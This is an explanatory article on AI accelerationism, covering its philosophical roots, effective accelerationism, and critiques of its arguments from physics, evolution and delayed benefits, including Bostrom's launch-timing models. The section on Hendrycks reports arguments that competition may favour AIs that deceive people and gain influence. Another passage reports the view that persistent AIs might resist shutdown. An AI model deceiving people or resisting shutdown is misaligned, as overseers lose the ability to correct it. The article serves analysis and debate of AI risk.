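# Accelerationism in AI and its bearing on catastrophic risk

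## What accelerationism in AI means and where it came from

Accelerationism in artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that AI development should go as fast as possible and that restrictions on developing or spreading AI should be opposed. This definition comes from the critics Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, who use it in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) when discussing people who might deliberately release dangerous AI systems. Accelerationists would object to being discussed in that context but would probably accept most of the definition's wording. The investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which covers only speed. He opposes restrictions later in the manifesto, where he lists enemies that include central planning and the precautionary principle,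 the idea that society should hold back a new technology while its dangers remain uncertain.

A person can hold one part of the definition without the other. A government might fund a crash programme to build AI sooner but forbid anyone to export the results. Someone else might want the freedom to share AI without caring how soon more powerful AI arrives. American technologists once sought the same freedom for encryption code, fighting export laws that treated it as a munition, as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The second part can also split, since a company may resent limits on its own research but welcome limits on who else gets the technology. The difference between speed and spread matters for risk because faster development leaves less time to test a system before people depend on it, while wider access increases the number of people who could misuse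 it.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model, add safeguards and withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

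Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish tools from agents. People use a tool, such as a hammer, for their own ends, while an AI agent acts on its own in pursuit of an open-ended goal, such as making a profit on the stock market. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. Both sides of the debate usually have a superintelligent agent in mind.

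Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Hendrycks and colleagues trace it to four sources: malicious use, competition that pushes developers to cut corners, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. They discuss accelerationism under malicious use. That category fits awkwardly because most accelerationists expect AI to do good, but the researchers argue that a powerful uncontrolled agent could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to do harm.

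### The word before the AI debate

The idea began as an argument about capitalism. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari suggested that the revolutionary path might be to go further into the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. The alternative they considered was for poor countries to withdraw from the world market. They argued that capitalism dissolves fixed customs and social structures, an effect they called deterritorialization, and that perhaps it had not yet dissolved enough. Marx had argued similarly in 1848, when he supported free trade because he thought it would hasten social revolution.

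Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in England, took up the idea in the 1990s with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, but gave it a very different goal. Deleuze and Guattari had advised some caution, but Land did not, as the left-wing theorist Alex Williams explained in a 2013 essay for the art and theory journal e-flux. Land saw capitalism as the real agent of history and thought it might eventually discard human beings as a drag on its progress.

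In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land explains accelerationism in terms of feedback. He begins with the thermostat, which uses negative feedback to keep a room at a set temperature. Capitalism, he argues, runs on positive feedback, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and each round strengthens the next. In his account, the process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

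AI was part of accelerationist thought early on. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) opens with "Meltdown", a talk Land gave at a conference in the English Midlands in the spring of 1994. It also describes his idea that capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes his best-known line from 1994, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Land meant this as a forecast, and he did not think anybody should try to prevent it.

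None of these people called themselves accelerationists at the time. The British critic Benjamin Noys supplied the name in 2010 as a criticism, mainly of the French writers of the 1970s. He summarized their reasoning as "the worse the better", meaning that if capitalism produces the forces that will destroy it, radicals should intensify capitalism.

The name remained in use after the criticism, and the idea soon divided into a left and a right branch. In 2013 Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for left accelerationism. They argued that capitalism now holds technology back and steers it towards trivial ends, and that the left should take over the existing systems of finance, production and logistics for collective purposes. Williams insisted in e-flux that technological change would not transform society without political action. Left accelerationists therefore wanted both speed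 and deliberate collective control, so they met only the first half of the modern definition.

Land, who represents the right branch, thought left accelerationism incoherent. He argued that anything able to keep accelerating society is capital by definition, so nobody can separate technological acceleration from capitalism. This argument depends heavily on his definition, which a reader who thinks public bodies can also drive technology forward has no reason to accept. He had a stronger case when he observed, by 2017, that left accelerationism had largely turned back into ordinary socialist politics. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, agrees that the left-wing movement has faded while the right-wing one has lasted.

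### Effective accelerationism and the manifesto

The version that matters most for AI policy began on Twitter. In May 2022 a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke. The name is a dig at effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos said he had worked in physics and joined a few other anonymous users, including one called bayeslord, who met online to talk about the meaning of life. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI from doing harm. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked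 on quantum computing at Google.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord published the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July 2022, about two months after the first posts. In a series of short points, they present the growth of intelligence as something that physics and evolution favour, and free markets as the best way to promote it.

The movement soon attracted people with money and influence. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, names Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among those who took an interest, and some of them added "e/acc" to their online names. She ties the movement's appeal to a wider feeling among many technologists that their industry had become timid. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems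 for at least six months.

Andreessen published the movement's most widely read statement, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", on 16 October 2023. He had already published "Why AI Will Save the World" that June, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto covers technology and markets in general, including AI. Andreessen does not use the label e/acc in the body of the text, but he says he believes in accelerationism and lists both Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". A month later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back. The critic Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, says the term entered the mainstream then. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist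 Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which the two men discuss the text.

E/acc kept one central idea from Land. Jezos and bayeslord call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because competition moves resources towards the firms and institutions that use them best, and a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the same emphasis. Andreessen also borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine". Jezos and bayeslord had already used the word "technocapital" in their 2022 notes. It means technology and markets seen as one self-reinforcing process that improves itself without central direction.

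But the manifesto's debt to Land is easy to overstate. It lists him as one of more than fifty "patron saints", and when Andreessen calls the market a form of intelligence, he immediately cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. A reader could reach the same view of markets from Hayek alone.

E/acc dropped Land's bleakness. Land sees no meaning in the process he describes, whereas Jezos and bayeslord find a purpose in the growth of civilisation and intelligence through the universe. Andreessen goes further and reverses Land's view of the place of human beings, writing that "All the machines work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. The founders of e/acc are closer to Land on this point. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence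 need not remain in living bodies, and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist.

Some accelerationists from the earlier movement found the new version tame. The blogger Xenogothic called it "centrist accelerationism" in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), and was amused when Tan defended the movement by describing himself as a moderate Democrat and centrist who wanted as much human abundance as possible.

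### The far-right doctrine of the same name

Security agencies and scholars of terrorism use "accelerationism" in a different sense, for a far-right doctrine also called militant accelerationism. Its followers believe that modern society is beyond saving and try to bring about its collapse through violence, so that a white ethnostate can replace it. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 recommended the strategy in his manifesto. Noys compares such attacks to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, where far-right groups used violence to destabilise the state and encourage authoritarian rule.

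Militant accelerationism and AI accelerationism have almost nothing in common except the name. Militants want social breakdown and hope to benefit from it, whereas AI accelerationists want growth and mostly expect existing institutions and markets to deliver it. The word may have reached the far right through online circles that read Land's later, anti-democratic writing, but American neo-Nazis were already promoting the violent strategy in the 1970s. If anything, the militants are closer than e/acc to the "worse the better" reasoning that Noys first attacked.

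They are easy to confuse. Vincent Lê's *The No-Human Future* (2026) begins with the head of Australia's security agency, who listed "accelerationists" among the country's terrorist threats in August 2024. A reader who knew the word only from Silicon Valley could badly misunderstand that warning.

### Four arguments for going faster

People adopt the e/acc label for different reasons. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that most adherents simply like new technology, think a rogue AI extremely unlikely, and see slowing AI as they would see banning penicillin. Someone replied that many, including Jezos, seem to care more about AI as humanity's successor. Successionism is the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans. People can hold this view without adopting the e/acc label. Hendrycks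 and colleagues quote statements along these lines from Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI scientists Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton.

Four separate arguments run through this material, and they differ most over what happens to human beings.

| Argument | Core claim | Representative | Expected fate of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and markets | Nature favours growing intelligence, and free markets promote it better than planners can | Beff Jezos and bayeslord | Intelligence and civilisation continue, perhaps not in human form |
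| Cost of delay | AI will save lives, so slowing it costs lives | Andreessen | Humans prosper, multiply and remain in charge |
| Succession | AI is the next stage after humanity | Richard Sutton, as quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues | AI may displace humans, who should not resist |
| Danger of restriction | Controls on AI concentrate power in governments and a few favoured firms | Andreessen | Survival is taken for granted; the threat is unaccountable power |

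One person can hold several of these at once, as Andreessen does. The first argument is also compatible with caring about human welfare. According to Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, Jezos and bayeslord have both said repeatedly that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord has described such work as valuable "reliability engineering". But they object to letting fear set the direction of technology.

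## The argument from physics, evolution and markets

The founders of e/acc wanted to show that acceleration follows from the laws of nature. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and bayeslord start from thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and disorder, and finish with advice about regulation. They wrote quickly and in fragments, so a reader has to supply some of the connections. Their argument runs roughly like this:

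1. **Dissipative adaptation.** Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this has happened.
2. **Evolution is a special case.** More copies of a thing use up free energy faster, so physics favours whatever copies itself well.
3. **Intelligence is faster adaptation.** A species needs generations to adjust to its surroundings, while an intelligent creature can spot a useful pattern and exploit it at once.
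4. **Capitalism is a form of intelligence.** Firms and states are "meta-organisms", and competition moves resources to those most useful to civilisation.
5. **Variance produces progress.** By a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness.
6. **Regulation suppresses variance.** Planners rely on crude models of a chaotic system that they can only partly observe, and they make the system more uniform in order to control it.
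7. **Biology has no special status.** Intelligence matters, and it may need other materials to spread beyond Earth.
8. **People should therefore speed the process up.** Accelerationists follow the "will of the universe".

### What the physics shows

Verdon and bayeslord credit the first step to the physicist Jeremy England and trace it back to work by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. The argument depends on a result that Crooks (1999) proved in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation* for small systems in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature.

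Crooks's example is a gas in a cylinder. Someone pushes the piston in at a steady rate and records the work, W, that this takes. Then they start from the compressed gas and pull the piston out at the same rate. Because the molecules move at random, the work differs a little on each run. The relation is:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp((W − ΔF) / kT)

Here P_F(W) is the probability that the compression takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the expansion gives the same amount back. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the two end states, which equals the least work needed for the compression. W − ΔF is therefore the wasted work. T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If no work is wasted, the ratio is 1, and the forward result and its reversal are equally likely. If the waste is 5kT, the forward result is about 150 times as likely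 as its reversal.

The relation is well supported. In *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, experimenters used focused laser light to pull single RNA molecules apart and let them refold, and the measurements agreed with the relation even when the process was far from equilibrium. But the exponential in the formula compares a process with its own reversal, not one possible future with another. Crooks's relation helps to explain why a log that has burned or rotted does not return to its original state, but it does not predict whether a particular log will burn or rot.

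England applied similar reasoning to living things. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, considered a flask with one bacterium that later holds two, and asked how likely the second was to fall back into the food it came from. The less likely that is, the more entropy the copying must produce. In its published form the bound is:

Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

where Δs is the entropy produced per copy (in units of k), g is the rate of copying and δ is the rate at which copies turn back into their ingredients. England calculated that an *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum heat. He also looked at a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. The bound requires about 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so the same reaction would need to release about 16, which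 means that DNA could not copy itself that way at that speed.

The bound rules out kinds of copying that don't meet a minimum requirement, but it does not predict which of the others will occur, and it has no term for intelligence.

Physicists disagree about how much even this establishes. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's relation by a different route and finds serious physics behind it. But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that living things rarely decay by reversing the process that built them. They break down into waste through separate reactions, whose speed has no general connection with how much entropy copying produces. Using the rate at which *E. coli* actually die, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy, which is correct but useless as a bound because the bacterium produces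 about 330 billion.

Dissipative adaptation is a later and more speculative idea. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) asked which of two outcomes is likelier when an outside force keeps driving a system. They found that this depends on how disordered each outcome is, how easily the system can get there and back, how much heat it gives off on the way, and how much that heat fluctuates. More heat makes an outcome likelier only if the other three stay fixed, and they state that they do not predict that systems maximise average dissipation. Their simplest example is a particle between two identical energy wells. When an outside force shakes one well and the barrier in front of it, the particle hops that way more often, and gives off heat when it does. The example shows a real bias towards dissipation, but that falls far short of showing that physics favours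 civilisation.

The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) supports a more generous reading. It concludes from England's work that systems are more likely to follow paths with higher dissipation, and that self-copying systems can take this further, which is close to what Verdon and bayeslord wrote. But Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, calls the idea "still somewhat controversial" because a path that absorbs work is more likely than its reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point. Marsh also cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which a toy chemical system settled into states that absorbed less work than the earlier ones. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) adds that some models of molecular motors become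 less efficient when driven harder.

Even if physics did favour dissipation, it would not follow that it favours intelligence. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the firefighters do. In a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon marvelled that a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts, while he guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model needs something like a megawatt. His company, Extropic, is trying to build chips that get 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. This is a sensible goal for someone who values intelligence, but valuing dissipation would give him no reason to prefer the brain to the model.

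### What Fisher's theorem shows

Fisher's theorem does more of the political work, because it supports the claim that regulation slows progress. Fitness here means the average number of offspring. For organisms that reproduce in separate generations and pass their fitness on unchanged, the theorem says:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Suppose a population has two equally common types, with fitness 1.0 and 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.1. Each type lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01, and the theorem predicts that the mean will rise by 0.01 / 1.1, or about 0.009. Counting directly gives the same result, since after one generation the fitter type makes up 54.5% of the population and the mean is 1.109.

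The calculation is the same whatever the fitter type does. The type could be a wheat plant that resists drought, a virus that spreads better because it makes people cough more, or an app that keeps its users by making them angry. Fitness is a count of copies and leaves out the effect on everyone else. Similarly, a firm can thrive in a market while harming people who never bought its product.

The theorem is also a poor argument against intervention. Selection uses up the variance it depends on. In the example, the fitter type makes up about 99% of the population after 25 generations, and mean fitness has almost stopped rising. Continued progress requires new variety, which in biology comes mainly from mutation. In an economy it might come from new firms, and competition law that breaks up a monopoly could preserve variance that an unregulated market would destroy. Suppressing variance can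 also raise the average. If a regulator removed the 1.0 type at the start, mean fitness would immediately rise to 1.2.

The obvious reply, which Verdon and bayeslord make, is that no regulator knows in advance which type is worse. They say that officials see only part of a complex system, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt official at the top can spoil the whole structure. This is a much better argument than the one from Fisher, and Hayek made a similar one without appealing to thermodynamics. It is a strong reason to let many firms try many things, at least where a failed experiment hurts mainly the people who ran it.

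In the Manifold interview, Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would accept as much variance as they could get, provided that the risk of a disaster for humanity stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that this is impossible because disruptive innovations are themselves extreme and unpredictable events. He argued that preventing extreme events would also prevent these innovations, leaving a rigid system that fails when the world changes.

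That is a fair warning about blunt rules, since a licensing system that only large companies could satisfy would block good surprises along with bad ones. But it is sometimes possible to restrict the bad without losing the good. Governments restrict work with smallpox, for example, and still develop vaccines. Verdon also compared acceleration to investing, where people who take calculated risks see their wealth compound while the wealth of cautious people stagnates. But wealth stops compounding once an investor loses everything. If a bet triples investors' money half the time and otherwise takes all of it, then after ten rounds their average wealth is about 58 times what they started with, but only about one in 1,024 has any money left. A market with thousands of investors can survive those losses. Humanity is in the position of a single investor, so if AI carries even a modest risk of extinction,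 the average outcome is the wrong basis for deciding whether to take that risk.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics and biology were right, and the universe did tend towards greater intelligence, it would not follow that anyone should help bring that about. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. A conclusion about what people should do needs at least one premise about what is worth having.

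A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrates the point with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. Similarly, under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy in an isolated system tends to increase, and on the usual view the stars will eventually burn out, but nobody thinks this is a reason to make them burn out sooner.

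Verdon's best response is to appeal to self-interest instead of the universe. In the Manifold interview, he uses "accelerate or die" to mean that every gene, idea and institution competes to survive, and those that stop adapting lose out to those that continue. This avoids Hume's objection because it starts from something people already want. On this argument, people who want their family, culture or country to last need to keep adapting.

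But keeping up is different from going as fast as possible, and a group that wants to last also has to avoid being destroyed by its own inventions. Verdon also acknowledges that a lineage that changes very quickly loses its connection with what it was, though he says one that stays the same becomes less fit and dies out. Rapid change could therefore defeat the purpose for someone who wants human beings in particular to survive. Verdon says he is at peace with every path, including machines with no remaining link to humans, but others may reasonably disagree.

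Verdon also proposes replacing happiness with persistence as the measure of good. He argues that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether a creature is likely to survive, and that a society that maximised pleasure would end up with slot machines, drugs and endless short videos. Physicists can measure captured free energy, but he doubts that suffering is an objective quantity.

The complaint about slot machines has some force against a crude version of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Verdon's alternative has worse problems. It is easy to measure, but so is mass, and nobody thinks that heavier civilisations are better. Verdon does not seem to accept his own standard fully. When Hsu asked for a nightmare scenario in which the people worried about AI got their way, Verdon described a world government that used AI to control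 everyone, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He did predict that such a world would stagnate and fall to an asteroid, which is an objection about persistence. But he also said it would be "no way to live", a judgement about quality of life of the kind he had proposed to do without.

It is also unclear how much choice he thinks people have. He says progress is inevitable and nobody has the power to stop it. Later in the same conversation he says the world is far more steerable than most people think, and credits e/acc with keeping the United States from over-regulating AI. These claims are consistent if people can't change where progress leads but can change how it gets there, and he does say they can avoid causing needless suffering along the way. In that case the dispute is about which course causes less suffering, which can't be determined from the second law.

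### The claim about zombies

Verdon and bayeslord anticipated the worry that machines in a future without humans might have no inner life. Philosophers use "zombie" for a being that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says there is no need to worry about creating zombies, because conscious intelligences would outcompete them.

Verdon and bayeslord give almost no argument that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones. Selection acts on what a system does, so if a conscious and an unconscious machine behaved identically and used the same resources, selection would favor neither. If consciousness used extra energy and added nothing to performance, selection would favor the unconscious machine. The claim holds only if consciousness improves performance in a way that no unconscious process could match with the same resources, and nobody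 has shown that it does. Elsewhere in the same text, they suggest that consciousness appears automatically once intelligence is large and complex enough. If so, highly intelligent unconscious machines could not exist, and conscious ones would have nothing to outcompete. By 2026 Verdon was more tentative, telling Hsu only that whether machines are conscious was becoming a serious question. The answer matters a great deal to anyone who thinks AI could be a worthy successor to humanity.

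### The same premise, the opposite advice

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the overview of catastrophic risks that the definition of accelerationism comes from, also thinks evolution will shape AI. But in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that this is a reason for alarm. Natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how well they spread, even without genes or bodies. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers produce many versions, build new ones from old ones, and keep those that do best.

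Hendrycks then argued that competition will, over time, favour AIs that take over human roles, gain influence, and deceive people where deception works. Companies and armed forces will hand more decisions to whichever systems give them an edge, and a firm that insists on human approval at every step may lose to one that does not. Evolution has also produced altruism, but mainly through mechanisms such as kinship and the exchange of favours. AIs are not our relatives, and humans may have little to offer systems that can do everything better. Hendrycks therefore recommended working on the motives that developers build into AIs, limiting what AIs can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

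A weak point in the argument is that developers choose among AI systems deliberately. This is more like dog breeding than natural selection, and breeders have made some dogs very gentle. Customers also generally want AI that follows instructions. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on competition being strong enough, and hidden misbehaviour hard enough to detect, that developers end up selecting for traits they would not have chosen.

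Verdon gives a version of this reply in the Manifold interview. He says people who fear AI imagine a greedy animal that evolved to guard against threats, whereas current systems start up, do some work from their notes and shut down, with little or no interest in their own survival. He adds that trade already aligns people with corporations, which are not purely human intelligences either, and could also align people with machines. But he allows that AI systems could become more interested in survival if they begin to persist over time, and he warns that threatening to unplug them might then provoke a conflict. He also holds that every system acts to maximise its own persistence. Together, these views bring him close to Hendrycks's prediction. They differ mainly over the remedy. Hendrycks would restrain the competition that selects for such systems, while Verdon would spread AI widely so that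 no single system or owner can dominate.

Verdon told Hsu's colleague John Greer that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because so little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should exert only a little control, as when a central bank sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to firms. He accepts that AI may eventually need some regulation, but thinks that none is best until people understand the technology better. This position owes much more to Hayek than to Crooks, and it is compatible with more regulation than Verdon currently supports. For example, a simple rule that made developers pay for the harm their systems cause would also involve very little central control.

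## The argument that delay costs lives

A more persuasive argument for acceleration than the one from physics starts from the value almost everyone places on saving lives. If a vaccine that would save a million lives a year arrives in 2031 instead of 2030, a million people die who could have lived. Accelerationists apply the same reasoning to AI because they expect it to speed up all of medicine and lift billions of people out of poverty.

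In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted this passage as an example of his faith in technology and dislike of regulation. Andreessen also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that could have saved them. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* applied the claim to regulation in its headline. Andreessen's wording is broader, since it also covers a company that chooses to slow down.

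The word "murder" is hard to defend. It normally means killing someone on purpose, and a legislator who votes for safety tests does not intend anyone's death. Holding people who slow AI responsible for everyone it would have saved also means holding people who hurry it responsible for everyone it kills. Fortune (2023) made a similar point by asking about the lives that AI could end. But the argument about delay works without the word "murder". A drug regulator who takes an extra year to approve a good medicine lets some patients die, even though nobody would call the regulator a murderer.

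The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, has given the most careful version of the argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. He expects a superintelligent AI that shared human aims to cure those diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a recent book that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone will still die, most of them within a few decades.

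### How much safety would justify a year's delay

Delay could also save lives, if developers used the time to make AI less likely to cause extinction. The following calculation, which is this reference's own arithmetic, shows how much safer a year's delay would have to make it. About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Suppose that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, so that a year's delay costs 60 million lives. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by r, it saves r × 8 billion present lives on average. The two are equal when:

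r = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points

A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore save 80 million people on average, while at most 60 million would die because of the delay. If the delay cut the risk only to 9.5%, it would save 40 million on average and might not be justified.

The assumption that AI would prevent every death from its first day is very generous. If it could prevent only a fifth of them, the threshold would fall to 0.15 points. The threshold also falls if future generations count, because extinction would prevent them from being born. The table adds 80 billion future people, roughly the number who would be born in the next 600 years at today's birth rate.

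| Who counts | Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost through a year's delay | Lives lost through extinction | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | All | 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 points |
| People alive today | A fifth | 12 million | 8 billion | 0.15 points |
| Also 80 billion future people | All | 60 million | 88 billion | 0.07 points |
| Also 80 billion future people | A fifth | 12 million | 88 billion | 0.01 points |

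These figures treat every death as equally bad. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill children too. If the average person alive has 40 years left, and AI would give each person it saved another ten, counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the first threshold from 0.75 to about 0.19 points. But if AI cured ageing, an 85-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the threshold would return to roughly 0.75.

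Nobody knows how much risk a year's delay would remove. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period in which AI systems take over AI research and then surpass human scientists. Assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed, Gan finds that extending this period by one more month lowers the chance by about 2 percentage points, well above the break-even figure of about 0.06 points. However, Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. In the model, delay can also increase the risk. If all the danger came from using AI, and stronger systems were no more dangerous than weaker ones, slower development would only keep people exposed for longer.

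### When future generations count

Eighty billion future people is far fewer than the number Bostrom used two decades earlier. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed about 10 trillion stars with 10 billion people around each, or 10²³ people at a time. On that basis, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10 trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run human minds.

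Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The founders of e/acc also want civilisation to spread through the universe, so they ought to find this argument hard to answer, unless they would be content for AI to spread without humans.

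The figure of 10 million years assumes that waiting does no harm beyond the lost time. If humanity might destroy itself in the meantime, for example with engineered diseases, and AI could prevent this, then even people who care mostly about the distant future have a reason to hurry. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from AI. In that model, waiting makes sense as long as the odds of surviving the launch of AI improve faster than other dangers accumulate. If the other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. That is about a million times Bostrom's figure, though still well below 0.75. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

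### When only people alive today count

Many people doubt that anyone is harmed by never being born. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how things go for people who exist, so extinction is bad because it kills them, not because it prevents future lives. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this view strengthens the case for speed. If people alive today might live long enough to benefit from far more advanced technology, they could miss out by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the technology arrives, and faster development reduces the second risk.

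His 2026 paper works this out in detail. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient with fatal heart disease. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching the system carries a probability x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy when:

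(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the most important option, which is to launch later, when the system is safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. On his assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

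P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and P* is about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a wide range of cases, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
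|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety work is very quick, because it is soon finished, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom adds other considerations, such as a preference for benefits that come sooner and an aversion to gambling with one's life. These change the length of the delays, but the general pattern remains. In a version of the model that includes both and assumes life is twice as good after superintelligence, a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about 13 months, after which the launch would still have an 18% chance of killing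 everyone.

A more realistic version separates the years before anyone can build such a system from the time just afterwards. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second period, when researchers have the real system to study, so he advises reaching that point quickly and then slowing down ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). The best pause at that point is usually between a few months and a few years. In one case, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year until the system exists. The best pause is then less than four months. If people could also shorten the five years, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and study it for 1.3 years before launching it.

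Only half of this advice is accelerationist, because the final pause requires someone able and willing to hold back a finished system. Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses, which might come too early, drive research underground or into the armed forces, or become permanent. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

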